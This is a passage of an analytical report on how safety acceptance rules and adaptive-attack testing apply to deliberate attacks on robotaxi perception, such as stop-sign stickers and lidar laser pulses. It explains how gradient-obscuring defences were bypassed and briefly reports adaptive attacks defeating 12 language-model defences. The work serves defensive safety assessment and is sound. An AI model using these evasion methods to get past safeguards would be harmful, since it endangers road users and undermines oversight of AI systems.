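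Suppose a countermeasure costs $10 million a year and averts two deaths per attack, and the disproportion factor is three. The US Department of Transportation currently values a prevented death at $14.2 million. The break-even frequency is then 10/(3 × 14.2 × 2), or about 0.12 attacks a year (one every 8.5 years).

British law does not fix the disproportion factor. A factor of 1 would put the break-even point at one attack every 2.8 years, and a factor of 10 would put it at one every 28 years. The value of a prevented death matters less. With the department's 2012 figure of $9.1 million, the break-even point would be one attack every 5.5 years. But the two assessors' estimates of attack frequency for the robotaxi fleet differed far more, by a factor of 2,000, from one attack in a thousand years to two a year.

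Under these assumptions, the countermeasure is worth 3 × 14.2 × 2 = $85.2 million per attack. An assessor who expects one attack in a thousand years would therefore require the operator to spend up to $85,200 a year on it, while an assessor who expects two attacks a year would require up to $170.4 million a year.

| Yearly cost of the countermeasure | Break-even frequency | Verdict at one attack in 1,000 years | Verdict at two attacks a year |
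|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | One in 1,700 years | Required | Required |
| $10 million | One in 8.5 years | Not required | Required |
| $200 million | 2.3 a year | Not required | Not required |

The assessors agree about the very cheap countermeasure and the very expensive one. This is an advantage of ALARP, because assessors only need to know whether the frequency of attacks is above or below the break-even point, not exactly how often attacks occur. A simple software filter might be cheap enough for everyone to agree on, but a second perception system would probably fall in the wide range where the verdict depends on the assessor's guess.

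There is not yet enough driving data to replace that guess. By the rule of three, the developer would need 6.4 billion miles without an attack to show that attacks on the fleet are rarer than 0.12 a year. That is more than 20 times Waymo's driverless total.

Attackers can also reduce the number of deaths averted. If the countermeasure makes half of the attackers switch to another method that is just as deadly, it averts one death per attack on average instead of two, and the break-even point moves to one attack every 4.3 years.

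Regulators do not always need this calculation. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that ALARP in practice depends on whether a company could or should have reduced a particular risk further, whatever the overall rate of harm. This test works well for a known attack with a cheap defence. If most manufacturers already use a filter, a developer who leaves it out will struggle to justify the omission at any plausible attack frequency. For a new attack, there is no established practice to compare the developer with.

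### ALARP adapted for security

Security specialists have tried to keep the idea of proportionate spending without estimating how often attacks happen. The most relevant attempt for vehicles is BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British code of practice (PAS 11281) on security risks that could compromise safety. Its starting principle is that a safety case that ignores security is incomplete. According to its annex on risk assessment, attacks typically create no new hazards, but they can turn a hazard that engineers had dismissed as incredible into a plausible one.

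According to the annex, the frequency of attacks is less stable than the frequency of accidents, and an attacker may defeat several safety barriers that engineers had treated as independent.

BSI suggests designing the system to withstand attackers up to a chosen level of capability, on a scale from 1 to 5 borrowed from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A level 4 attacker, such as a well-organised criminal group, can spend several person-weeks on a system and use every publicly available tool. A level 5 attacker, such as a hostile state, can spend several person-years and develop new attacks for that system. For attackers above the chosen level, the organisation may presume that it cannot prevent the attack, and it relies on resilience and incident management to keep people safe.

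The code still expects the risk from attacks to be tolerable. But when it discusses what is proportionate, it refers to the impact on society if the attack succeeds, and so assumes the attack happens. Other industries do something similar. Nuclear sites plan against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. (The UK nuclear regulator's security principles were among BSI's sources.) IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the attacker's skills, resources and motivation.

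HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, offers a simpler way to avoid estimating how often attacks will happen. It recommends requiring vehicles that use wireless data to stay safe even if the signals disappear or someone corrupts them. An assessor can test this by corrupting the signals. The same rule is harder to apply to cameras and lidar, because a vehicle can drive without a data link but not without any reliable view of the road.

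These approaches make it easier for assessors to agree, because all assessors work with the same kind of attacker. However, the decision about cost still depends on how often attacks would happen. If withstanding level 4 attackers costs an extra $10 million a year and averts two deaths per attack, the spending passes the ALARP calculation only if such attacks would happen at least once every 8.5 years. Whoever chooses the level has in effect made that judgement about frequency. It is probably better for a government with access to intelligence reports to make it once than for each developer to make it separately, but an assessor who sees only the chosen level cannot check it.

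BSI does not claim to have eliminated the problem. Its code allows for a numerical risk estimate for attacks up to the chosen level, which would again need a frequency. BSI also warns that security estimates may need updating more often than safety estimates, for example after a new attack tool is released.

### GAMAB and the choice of a reference system

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) comes from French railways and requires a new system to be overall at least as good as a reference system. The assessor needs to know the risk of both systems and which harms to count. Unlike ALARP, the rule does not involve costs, so a developer who meets it has no further duty to improve.

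For railways, including sabotage probably makes little difference to the comparison. A new metro line faces much the same vandals as an old one, and an obstacle on the track endangers trains on both. For a robotaxi fleet, the obvious reference system is the human-driven traffic it replaces, which is also open to sabotage. Someone who removes a stop sign endangers human drivers as well as robotaxis. Some attacks are worse for human drivers. A laser pointer that dazzles a driver, for example, may have little effect on a car that can also use radar.

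Other attacks, such as computed sticker patterns and laser pulses fired into a lidar, have no counterpart for human drivers. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* similarly points out that malicious third parties can take control of automated vehicles in ways that are impossible with traditional ones.

Suppose human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to recent US rates. They would cause 3 deaths a year over the fleet's annual 250 million miles. Suppose also that 1 percent of these, or 0.03 deaths a year, result from sabotage (an invented figure). The robotaxis cause 1.25 deaths a year in ordinary driving. How many deaths from attacks GAMAB allows then depends on what the assessor compares.

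| Deaths compared | Human-driven traffic, per year | Deaths from these attacks allowed for the fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths together | 3 | 1.75 |
| Deaths from sabotage only | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Deaths from attacks that work only on machines | 0 | 0 |

The word "overall" supports comparing all deaths together, which allows 58 times as many deaths from attacks as comparing sabotage with sabotage would. Comparing only attacks that work on machines would rule out any fleet with an exploitable weakness in its perception, which is probably every fleet. An assessor could also leave sabotage out on both sides, and the fleet would then pass with 1.25 deaths against 2.97, however easy it was to attack.

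Once robotaxis are common, an operator might also use an existing fleet as the reference system. If that fleet causes 1.25 deaths a year in ordinary driving and 0.5 from attacks, a new fleet with the same crash record and the same weakness would pass with no margin. GAMAB would then prevent security from getting worse overall, but it would give operators no reason to fix a weakness they all share.

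### Positive risk balance and the human baseline

Positive risk balance comes from the 2017 report of the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving. Koopman and Widen trace it to two of the commission's rules. Under the first, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. Under the second, technically unavoidable residual risks can be acceptable if the balance is positive. The German car industry in particular has since used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety.

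The robotaxi fleet causes 1.25 deaths a year in ordinary driving, where human drivers would cause 3 over the same miles, so it saves 1.75 lives a year. An attack every 20 years, on average, that killed 35 people would kill an average of 1.75 people a year and cancel that saving. If such attacks were rarer, the risk balance would be positive.

The result depends heavily on the human baseline. Koopman and Widen cite about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom.

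| Human baseline | Human-caused deaths over 250 million miles | Lives saved per year | Interval at which a 35-death attack cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death per 74 million miles | 3.4 | 2.1 | 16 years |
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles | 3.0 | 1.75 | 20 years |
| One death per 192 million miles | 1.3 | 0.05 | 670 years |

A fair baseline would also need to match the roads, weather, drivers and vehicles. Koopman and Widen describe a comparison between a new automated car in fair weather on empty city streets and an average human driver in a 12-year-old car who also drives in snow and at twilight. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate by a factor of about five. A developer could make the risk margin left for attacks much larger by choosing an unsuitable baseline, without changing the vehicle.

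An operator might also report a positive balance for years even if the true balance is zero. If attacks that each kill 35 people happen once every 20 years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that none will happen in the first ten years.

### Whether lives saved can offset deaths from attacks

Subtracting the lives saved in ordinary driving from the deaths caused by attacks is controversial even with a perfect forecast. Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses, and they doubt that society would accept it. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought that automated vehicles that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable.

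This objection is particularly relevant to attacks, because an attacker can choose the victims. The lives saved would be spread across all road users, but an attacker might target robotaxis outside a particular school or place of worship. Menon and Alexander add that a total does not show who bears the risk or whether they have agreed to the change.

Koopman and Widen also argue that courts do not offset harms against benefits in this way. Someone who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty of a later homicide, and 40 years of careful driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk. They want a computer driver to meet the same standard in each case. In an attack, the attacker bears most of the blame, but Koopman and Widen would not let an operator leave a crash out of its safety figures merely because someone else was at fault. In their example, other drivers rear-end a fleet's cars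 twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, and the operator blames the other driver every time. Assigning blame does not make the people in those crashes any safer. By the same reasoning, deaths from attacks belong in the total.

Defenders of netting reply that people die while regulators wait for a better system. Koopman and Widen attribute this argument to the RAND researchers Kalra and Groves, whose 2017 report popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate from this work that doing so would lead to 500,000 fewer road deaths over 50 years than a more cautious policy. They also concede that pedestrians were never asked to consent to the risk from human drivers, so the lack of consent is not unique to robotaxis.

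The argument about delay is strong if attacks are rare. Suppose an attack that kills 35 people would happen once in 100 years, causing 0.35 deaths a year on average. The fleet still saves 1.75 − 0.35 = 1.4 lives a year, so keeping it off the road for five years to fix the weakness would lead to about seven more deaths. If the attack would happen once in ten years, it would cause 3.5 deaths a year on average, and the same delay would save almost nine lives. The defenders' conclusion therefore depends on an attack frequency that they cannot measure either.

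Netting is a reasonable way to choose between a fleet and no fleet, but those are rarely the only options. If a $50,000 filter would stop the attack, the operator can deploy the fleet with the filter. Positive risk balance does not require the filter as long as total risk stays below the human baseline, so good ordinary driving can offset poor security. Koopman and Widen describe a similar "risk subsidy", in which the safety gained from automatic emergency braking hides the harm from a computer driver that makes the car more dangerous. They propose requiring a positive risk balance alongside other conditions, including ALARP or an equivalent test for each behaviour and no net transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. For attacks, this combination would at least require the operator to install the cheap filter.

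A stricter threshold would also leave less room to offset attack deaths against the lives saved by safer driving. Koopman and Widen cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. That improvement would allow the robotaxi fleet 0.03 deaths a year, so a single attack that killed 35 people would use up the allowance for more than 1,100 years.

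### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU approval of fully automated driving systems. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to GAMAB with human driving as the reference. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

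A footnote gives 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the hypothetical fleet would drive its 250 million miles in 10 million hours, so the figure equates to one death a year. The fleet's 1.25 deaths would slightly exceed that, although the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so. The European Commission derived the figure from current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, which would contain no attacks on machine perception.

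The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover intentional tampering with the driving system and cybersecurity threats to its safety. But the regulation leaves the cybersecurity part to the analysis under UN Regulation 155, which provides no figure in deaths per hour. A sticker on a road sign is also hard to classify. It does not tamper with the driving system itself, but it can cause a missed detection, which the regulation gives as an example of a functional insufficiency. So attacks arguably count towards the overall level of risk, but the regulation provides no way to add them to the acceptance criterion.

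EU law limits how far a manufacturer can offset higher risk in one scenario with lower risk in another. Besides meeting an overall target, the manufacturer must show that the system is no riskier than manual driving in any safety-relevant scenario. If an approval authority treated a stop sign with stickers as such a scenario, a vehicle that missed the sign could fail however well it drove elsewhere, and the authority would not need to know how often people put stickers on signs. However, the manufacturer must generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and it could argue that a newly invented attack is not reasonably foreseeable.

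*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, and did not change the definition of unreasonable risk or the acceptance criterion. Its valet-parking rules are stricter in one respect, because the vehicle must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, at no more than 30 km/h. A low average collision rate cannot satisfy that requirement, but it is much easier to meet in a car park than on a motorway.

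### What the UN and UK rules require

The global rules adopted in June 2026 apply a similar comparison. Under their central principle, the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which reports on the January draft.

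A competent and careful driver is a more useful comparison for attacks than a national death rate. Such a driver would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it and stop, so a robotaxi that drives through has performed worse. An assessor can establish this on a test track without knowing how often such attacks occur. The comparison is less useful for a convincing counterfeit sign, which might fool the careful driver too.

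On a plain reading, the UN principle covers attacks wherever a careful driver would have coped. But manufacturers have a lot of freedom in applying it. Proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would ask them to explain how they use the comparison with a careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. A manufacturer could therefore compare average crash rates and leave out attacks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal from the engineering society SAE to treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after analysis of its frequency and severity. For a weakness that only an attacker would trigger, that analysis would again need a frequency that is unknown.

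In the United Kingdom, HORIBA MIRA's report advised against a universal number for acceptable risk. It proposed that manufacturers argue each case using ALARP, GAMAB, positive risk balance or a comparison with an average or a careful driver. For cybersecurity, it relied on Regulation 155. Under this approach, the same fleet could pass or fail depending on which rule its manufacturer chose. For example, the robotaxis with a $50,000 weakness would satisfy positive risk balance but fail ALARP.

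The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 narrows this choice by requiring ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act sets no numerical target for either aim, and neither aim mentions attackers.

Deaths from attacks should count against the aim of safer roads, because roads are less safe if more people die on them for any reason. But that aim allows lives saved in ordinary driving to offset deaths from attacks, so a fleet that saves 1.75 lives a year in ordinary driving could meet it despite a serious weakness. The comparison with careful and competent drivers could rule out the same fleet if assessors apply it to each situation, including a stop sign with stickers, but it allows the same offsetting if they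 apply it to the average over all driving.

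## What testing against adaptive attackers has shown about defences

Under any of these acceptance rules, a developer can add a defence to reduce the risk from attacks, but must then show that it works. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it and counting how many attacks succeed. The count depends heavily on whether they designed the attacks before or after they learned how the defence works.

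### Who chooses last

Suppose a developer can install filter A, which stops only patch 1, or filter B, which stops only patch 2. If the attacker has to choose a patch first, the developer installs the filter that stops it, and the attack never succeeds. If the developer has to choose first, the attacker uses the other patch and always succeeds. Let S(d, a) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. Then

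max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>d</sub> S(d, a) = 0, but min<sub>d</sub> max<sub>a</sub> S(d, a) = 1.

In each expression, the side written on the left chooses first. For any set of defences and attacks, the first expression is never larger than the second, so choosing last is never a disadvantage. A test on a fixed set of known patches lets the developer choose last, although the attacker does so on the road.

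Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive only if someone constructs it after the developer has completely specified the defence. Only the threat model limits the attacker. Their formula for adversarial training, a method of hardening neural networks, has the minimum and maximum in this order:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [max<sub>δ</sub> ℓ(x + δ; y; θ)]

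Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a small change to the pixels and ℓ the size of the network's error. The developer chooses the network's settings θ to keep the average error small, assuming the attacker will then find the change to each image that increases the error most.

When testers report several attacks together, it also matters whether they pick the strongest attack for the whole test set or for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the test images. The network's accuracy is 50 percent under either attack, but zero against an attacker who picks the better attack for each image. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image figure.

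### Defences that failed in 2018 and 2020

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to work even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set for the attacker in each defence's paper.

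These defences obscured the gradient but left the model's weaknesses in place, like muffling the clicks of the ten-dial lock in the earlier example. Some added a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Others added randomness, or a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attackers can work around all of these. If a step barely changes the image, they can run the defence normally but ignore that step when they calculate the gradient. If a step is random, they can average the gradient over many random draws.

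| Defence | Accuracy under attack, original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Transforming the image (strongest version) | Over 60% | 0% |

The original tests missed these weaknesses because their attacks got stuck. The original test of the resizing defence, for example, used an attack with a small set of fixed resizing patterns. The developers dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over random patterns defeated the defence.

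An assessor can check a test report for signs of this problem. An attack that is allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, and allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful. If the results break either rule, the attack was probably too weak to provide much evidence about the defence.

The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, and their published claims held up. But the better one classified only 47 percent of images correctly under attack.

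Developers responded by testing adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, although almost all had already been tested adaptively. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general.

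The attacks needed no new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it. Others had given their attack the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each type of object to check the classifier's answer. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker had to fool only the detector for that answer, but the original test tried to fool all the other detectors at once. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 percent. They had expected this defence to hold, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

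Both studies altered digital inputs directly, without using a printed patch or a laser, so they are better evidence about how defences are tested than about how easily someone could fool a car.

### Patch defences for object detectors

A more relevant study for vehicles is Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The task was to find people in images when a patch was meant to hide them. The researchers computed 94 patches against undefended detectors and applied them to ordinary photographs, producing 94,000 images. They scored each defence by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding people without raising false alarms. They then designed adaptive attacks against the defences. (Two of the 11 are certified defences, which rest on proofs, and the table leaves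 them out.)

| Defence | Average precision on fixed patches | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | Not applicable |
| NutNet | 76.5 | Weakened more than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | Weakened |
| SAC | 60.9 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 56.7 | Relatively robust |
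| DIFFender | 56.2 | Relatively robust |

The three defences that scored lowest on fixed patches were among the four whose scores fell least under adaptive attack. A developer choosing by fixed-patch scores would have picked NutNet, which scored slightly higher than PAD, without learning which of the two an adaptive attacker could weaken.

PAD did well in both tests, but it takes about 30 seconds to process an image. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 400 metres in that time. PAD also did worse than many of the other defences when the researchers photographed printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. In a car, that error could hide a pedestrian even when there is no attacker.

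There is also reason to doubt that PAD would withstand a better attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resilience to a large image-segmentation model that makes useful gradients hard to calculate, and DIFFender's to randomness. Most of the defences that failed in 2018 relied on the same two obstacles. The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more reassuring. These defences look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

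Retraining a detector on the latest attacks gives it partial protection against new ones. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers repeatedly computed a patch, trained the detector to cope with it and then computed a new patch against the improved detector. Later detectors did better than earlier ones, but recovered only part of their normal performance when they faced the next round of patches.

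Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 of them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly found rates near zero. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Attackers can try text on a chatbot far more easily than patches on a car, so the success rates themselves don't carry over to vehicles.

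### Whether adaptation is too hard on the road

A developer could object that these attackers worked under ideal conditions. On a road, the light changes, the car moves and other signals interfere, so an attack that has to fool both the perception system and its defence may be too delicate to work.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, argue that evading their attack detector would require very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disrupt. The detector checks whether images from overlapping cameras and successive moments are consistent. They tested it in a driving simulator on three known attacks: sound waves that blur the camera image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and digital changes that create ghost objects. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples. However, they had trained it on the same three attacks and assumed that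 the attacker did not know about it. They left adaptive attacks to future work, so their results neither support nor contradict their argument about evasion.

The objection is plausible for sound and radio attacks, because the attacker has to produce the signal at the right moment from a distance. It is weaker for printed patches, which an attacker can prepare at home and photograph from many angles. The averaging technique that defeated the random defences also lets attackers account for random changes in angle and size, and Zheng and colleagues computed their patches over such changes.

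Most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed, which also supports the objection. But the researchers reused published methods without adapting them to the cars' software or memory for signs.

An attacker without access to the software can still adapt by watching how it responds. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) trained attacks that adjusted themselves using only an image classifier's final decisions, and these attacks evaded defences designed to detect such probing. However, the attacks could send the classifier many images, which someone who can only watch passing robotaxis cannot do.

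Some developers test against both adaptive attackers, who know the defence, and attackers who do not know it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes the second kind as weaker but more realistic, and reports results for both. *AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for driving systems that compares several detectors, includes an adaptive attack that reduces the disagreement between them. A developer who thinks adapting an attack is too hard on the road can have a team attempt it on a test track.

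### What a failed attack proves

A single successful attack refutes a claim that no attack within stated limits works. If an attack fails, that proves only that these testers did not succeed with this budget. Sahu and colleagues' detector caught all 890 samples of each attack, so by the rule of three its miss rate is probably below about 0.3 percent. But that bound applies only to samples generated in the same way, and an adaptive attacker would generate different ones.

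Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defence can be trusted only if someone has tested it against an optimal attacker. An assessor cannot apply this standard literally, because nobody can tell from a failed attack whether a better one exists.

Failed attacks can be useful evidence that a defence works if the testers were good enough. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this severe testing, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises as the idea that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

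Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patch filter has an exploitable weakness. If a team that would find such a weakness 90 percent of the time fails to find one, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 percent. If the team would find it only 20 percent of the time, it falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent. It is hard to know how good a team is. The developers of the 13 defences in the 2020 study were mostly poor at finding weaknesses in their own work, so an assessor should give little weight to a developer's own failed attacks. An assessor could check an outside team by giving it defences with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

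Testers can also check whether more effort would have changed the result. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps in their attack and restarted it ten times from different points, which lowered the defence's accuracy by only one more percentage point. This made them fairly confident that they had estimated the accuracy closely, but they acknowledged that the estimate was still empirical.

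Researchers also agree more readily about a defence once an attack on it has succeeded. Competent people had reached very different verdicts when they tested the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked. The team then contacted the developers of all 13, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

### Herley's argument about security claims

The same asymmetry affects claims about which defences a vehicle needs. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that nobody can observe that a system is secure, because an attack may still come later. He concludes that no evidence can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require identifying a secure system without the measure. For example, Herley used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this does not disprove the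 claim that such passwords are insecure.

A claim that a measure is sufficient can be tested, because one successful attack refutes it. "This filter stops every printed patch of up to 30 by 30 centimetres" is therefore a better claim for a safety case than "A vehicle without this filter is not secure".

Herley warns that necessity claims make defences accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to long-term security decisions and argues that the accumulated waste makes systems less resilient. In a vehicle, an unnecessary defence could also make ordinary driving more dangerous, for example by filtering people out of the image.

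Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. The claim that a filter halves the success rate of a named attack on a test track can be refuted, because testers can run the attack with and without the filter. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" would make the claim impossible to refute, because a developer could always say that the testers were not motivated enough.

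In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue that this emphasis on falsification, which they found in a later survey by Herley and Paul van Oorschot, is outdated philosophy of science. In their view, scientists rarely test isolated logical statements and learn more from explaining how things work. They accept case studies and natural experiments as evidence alongside controlled trials, and they deny that refuting evidence is always definitive.

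Athalye and colleagues' most useful result was an explanation of why seven defences had seemed to work. An assessor can use it to question PAD, a defence they never tested. Even a successful attack needs interpretation, because a developer may dispute whether the patch was within the agreed size or the lighting within the operational design domain. But a safety claim is still easier to refute than to establish. If the claim specifies the size and lighting, one working patch that meets those conditions is enough to refute it, while an explanation of why patches should fail can still be wrong.

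*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a position between the two. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, it proposes that people improve security claims through counterexamples, much as mathematicians refine a theorem when someone finds an exception. For example, if a transparent sticker defeats a filter that had stopped every opaque one, the developer can restrict the claim to opaque stickers or improve the filter and test it again. Restricting the claim makes it more accurate, but the vehicle remains vulnerable to transparent stickers. Whichever the developer chooses, the resulting claim may not last, since *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says that all security claims have a lifetime.

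## Claims limited to attackers of a stated capability

Developers can also narrow a safety claim to attackers of a stated capability. For example, they might claim that no attacker with expert skills, ordinary equipment and a month to work can make the vehicle miss a stop sign. Such a claim does not cover stronger attackers, and it does not require an estimate of how often anyone will attack. BSI's five-level scale of attackers follows this approach, and evaluators of IT products and nuclear regulators have relied on similar claims for decades.

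### Certified products and nuclear sites

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. They rate attackers by attack potential, the effort an attack takes in terms of the adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation" (quoted in *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint*, 2014). An evaluation laboratory scores each attack on time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, and adds up the scores. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack that totals up to 9 requires "basic" attack potential, 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and above 24 "beyond-high". If a developer claims resistance to attackers of moderate potential, the laboratory tries attacks that score up to 19, and the claim does not cover attacks that score higher.

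The laboratory first has to find the relevant attacks, which is difficult for neural networks. A proposal for a new international standard, listed on the British standards body's website as BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, cites about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. A laboratory could discard attacks that need more than the target attack potential, but the existing scoring table has no guidance on deep learning. The proposal would restate the scoring factors in terms such as access to the model, computing time and number of queries. For automated driving, it would have laboratories assume that the attacker knows the training data, the network and its defences. The standard reached the comment stage of a working draft in February 2026, according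 to ISS's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*.

The design basis threat for nuclear sites specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and training, and any help from insiders. The state sets it and keeps the details secret. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets it for commercial power plants and tests their guards with mock assaults.

The state is also responsible for defending against many of the attackers beyond that level. The commission has long exempted plant operators from defending against enemies of the United States. When it revised its definition of the threat in 2007, it left active defence against hijacked aircraft to the military and the aviation-security agencies.

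Robotaxi operators have no such arrangement. Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, but it does not specify how capable an attacker the vehicle must withstand. ISO/SAE 21434 sets no thresholds for action, so each company can decide which risks to treat, as Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci point out in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. A government could set a level for vehicles, but it would struggle to take responsibility for the attackers above it, because it cannot guard every road sign the way it can help guard a few dozen power plants.

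### How the automotive standard scores an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 adapts the Common Criteria method to vehicles. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list its example scores:

| Factor | Levels and scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day (0), a week (1), a month (4), six months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
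| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill, such as experience with computer vision, while knowledge of the item means information about this product, such as the design of its perception network. The window of opportunity reflects how easily and for how long the attacker can access the target. Equipment ranges from things anyone can buy to several purpose-built devices.

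A total of 0 to 13 gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. These are the Common Criteria bands with the lowest two merged. The Common Criteria names describe the attack potential required, so an attack that needs high attack potential has low feasibility.

One rating can cover very different attackers. Of the 1,280 possible combinations of levels, 153 give a high rating. One is an expert with restricted information, a month to spend, unlimited access and standard equipment (4 + 6 + 3 = 13). Another is a layman with strictly confidential information, a week, easy access and standard equipment (1 + 11 + 1 = 13). An assessor needs a skilled team to test a claim against the first attacker, and an unskilled person who has been given the company's secrets to test it against the second.

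### An altered sign before and after publication

The illustrative scores below are for a sticker pattern that makes one model of robotaxi miss stop signs. They are based on the assumptions that the attacker can hire the car, and so needs no confidential information, and that developing the pattern takes specialised computing and test equipment.

| Factor | Before publication | After a paper explains the method | After someone posts a printable file |
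|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months (17) | Up to a month (4) | Up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0) | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |

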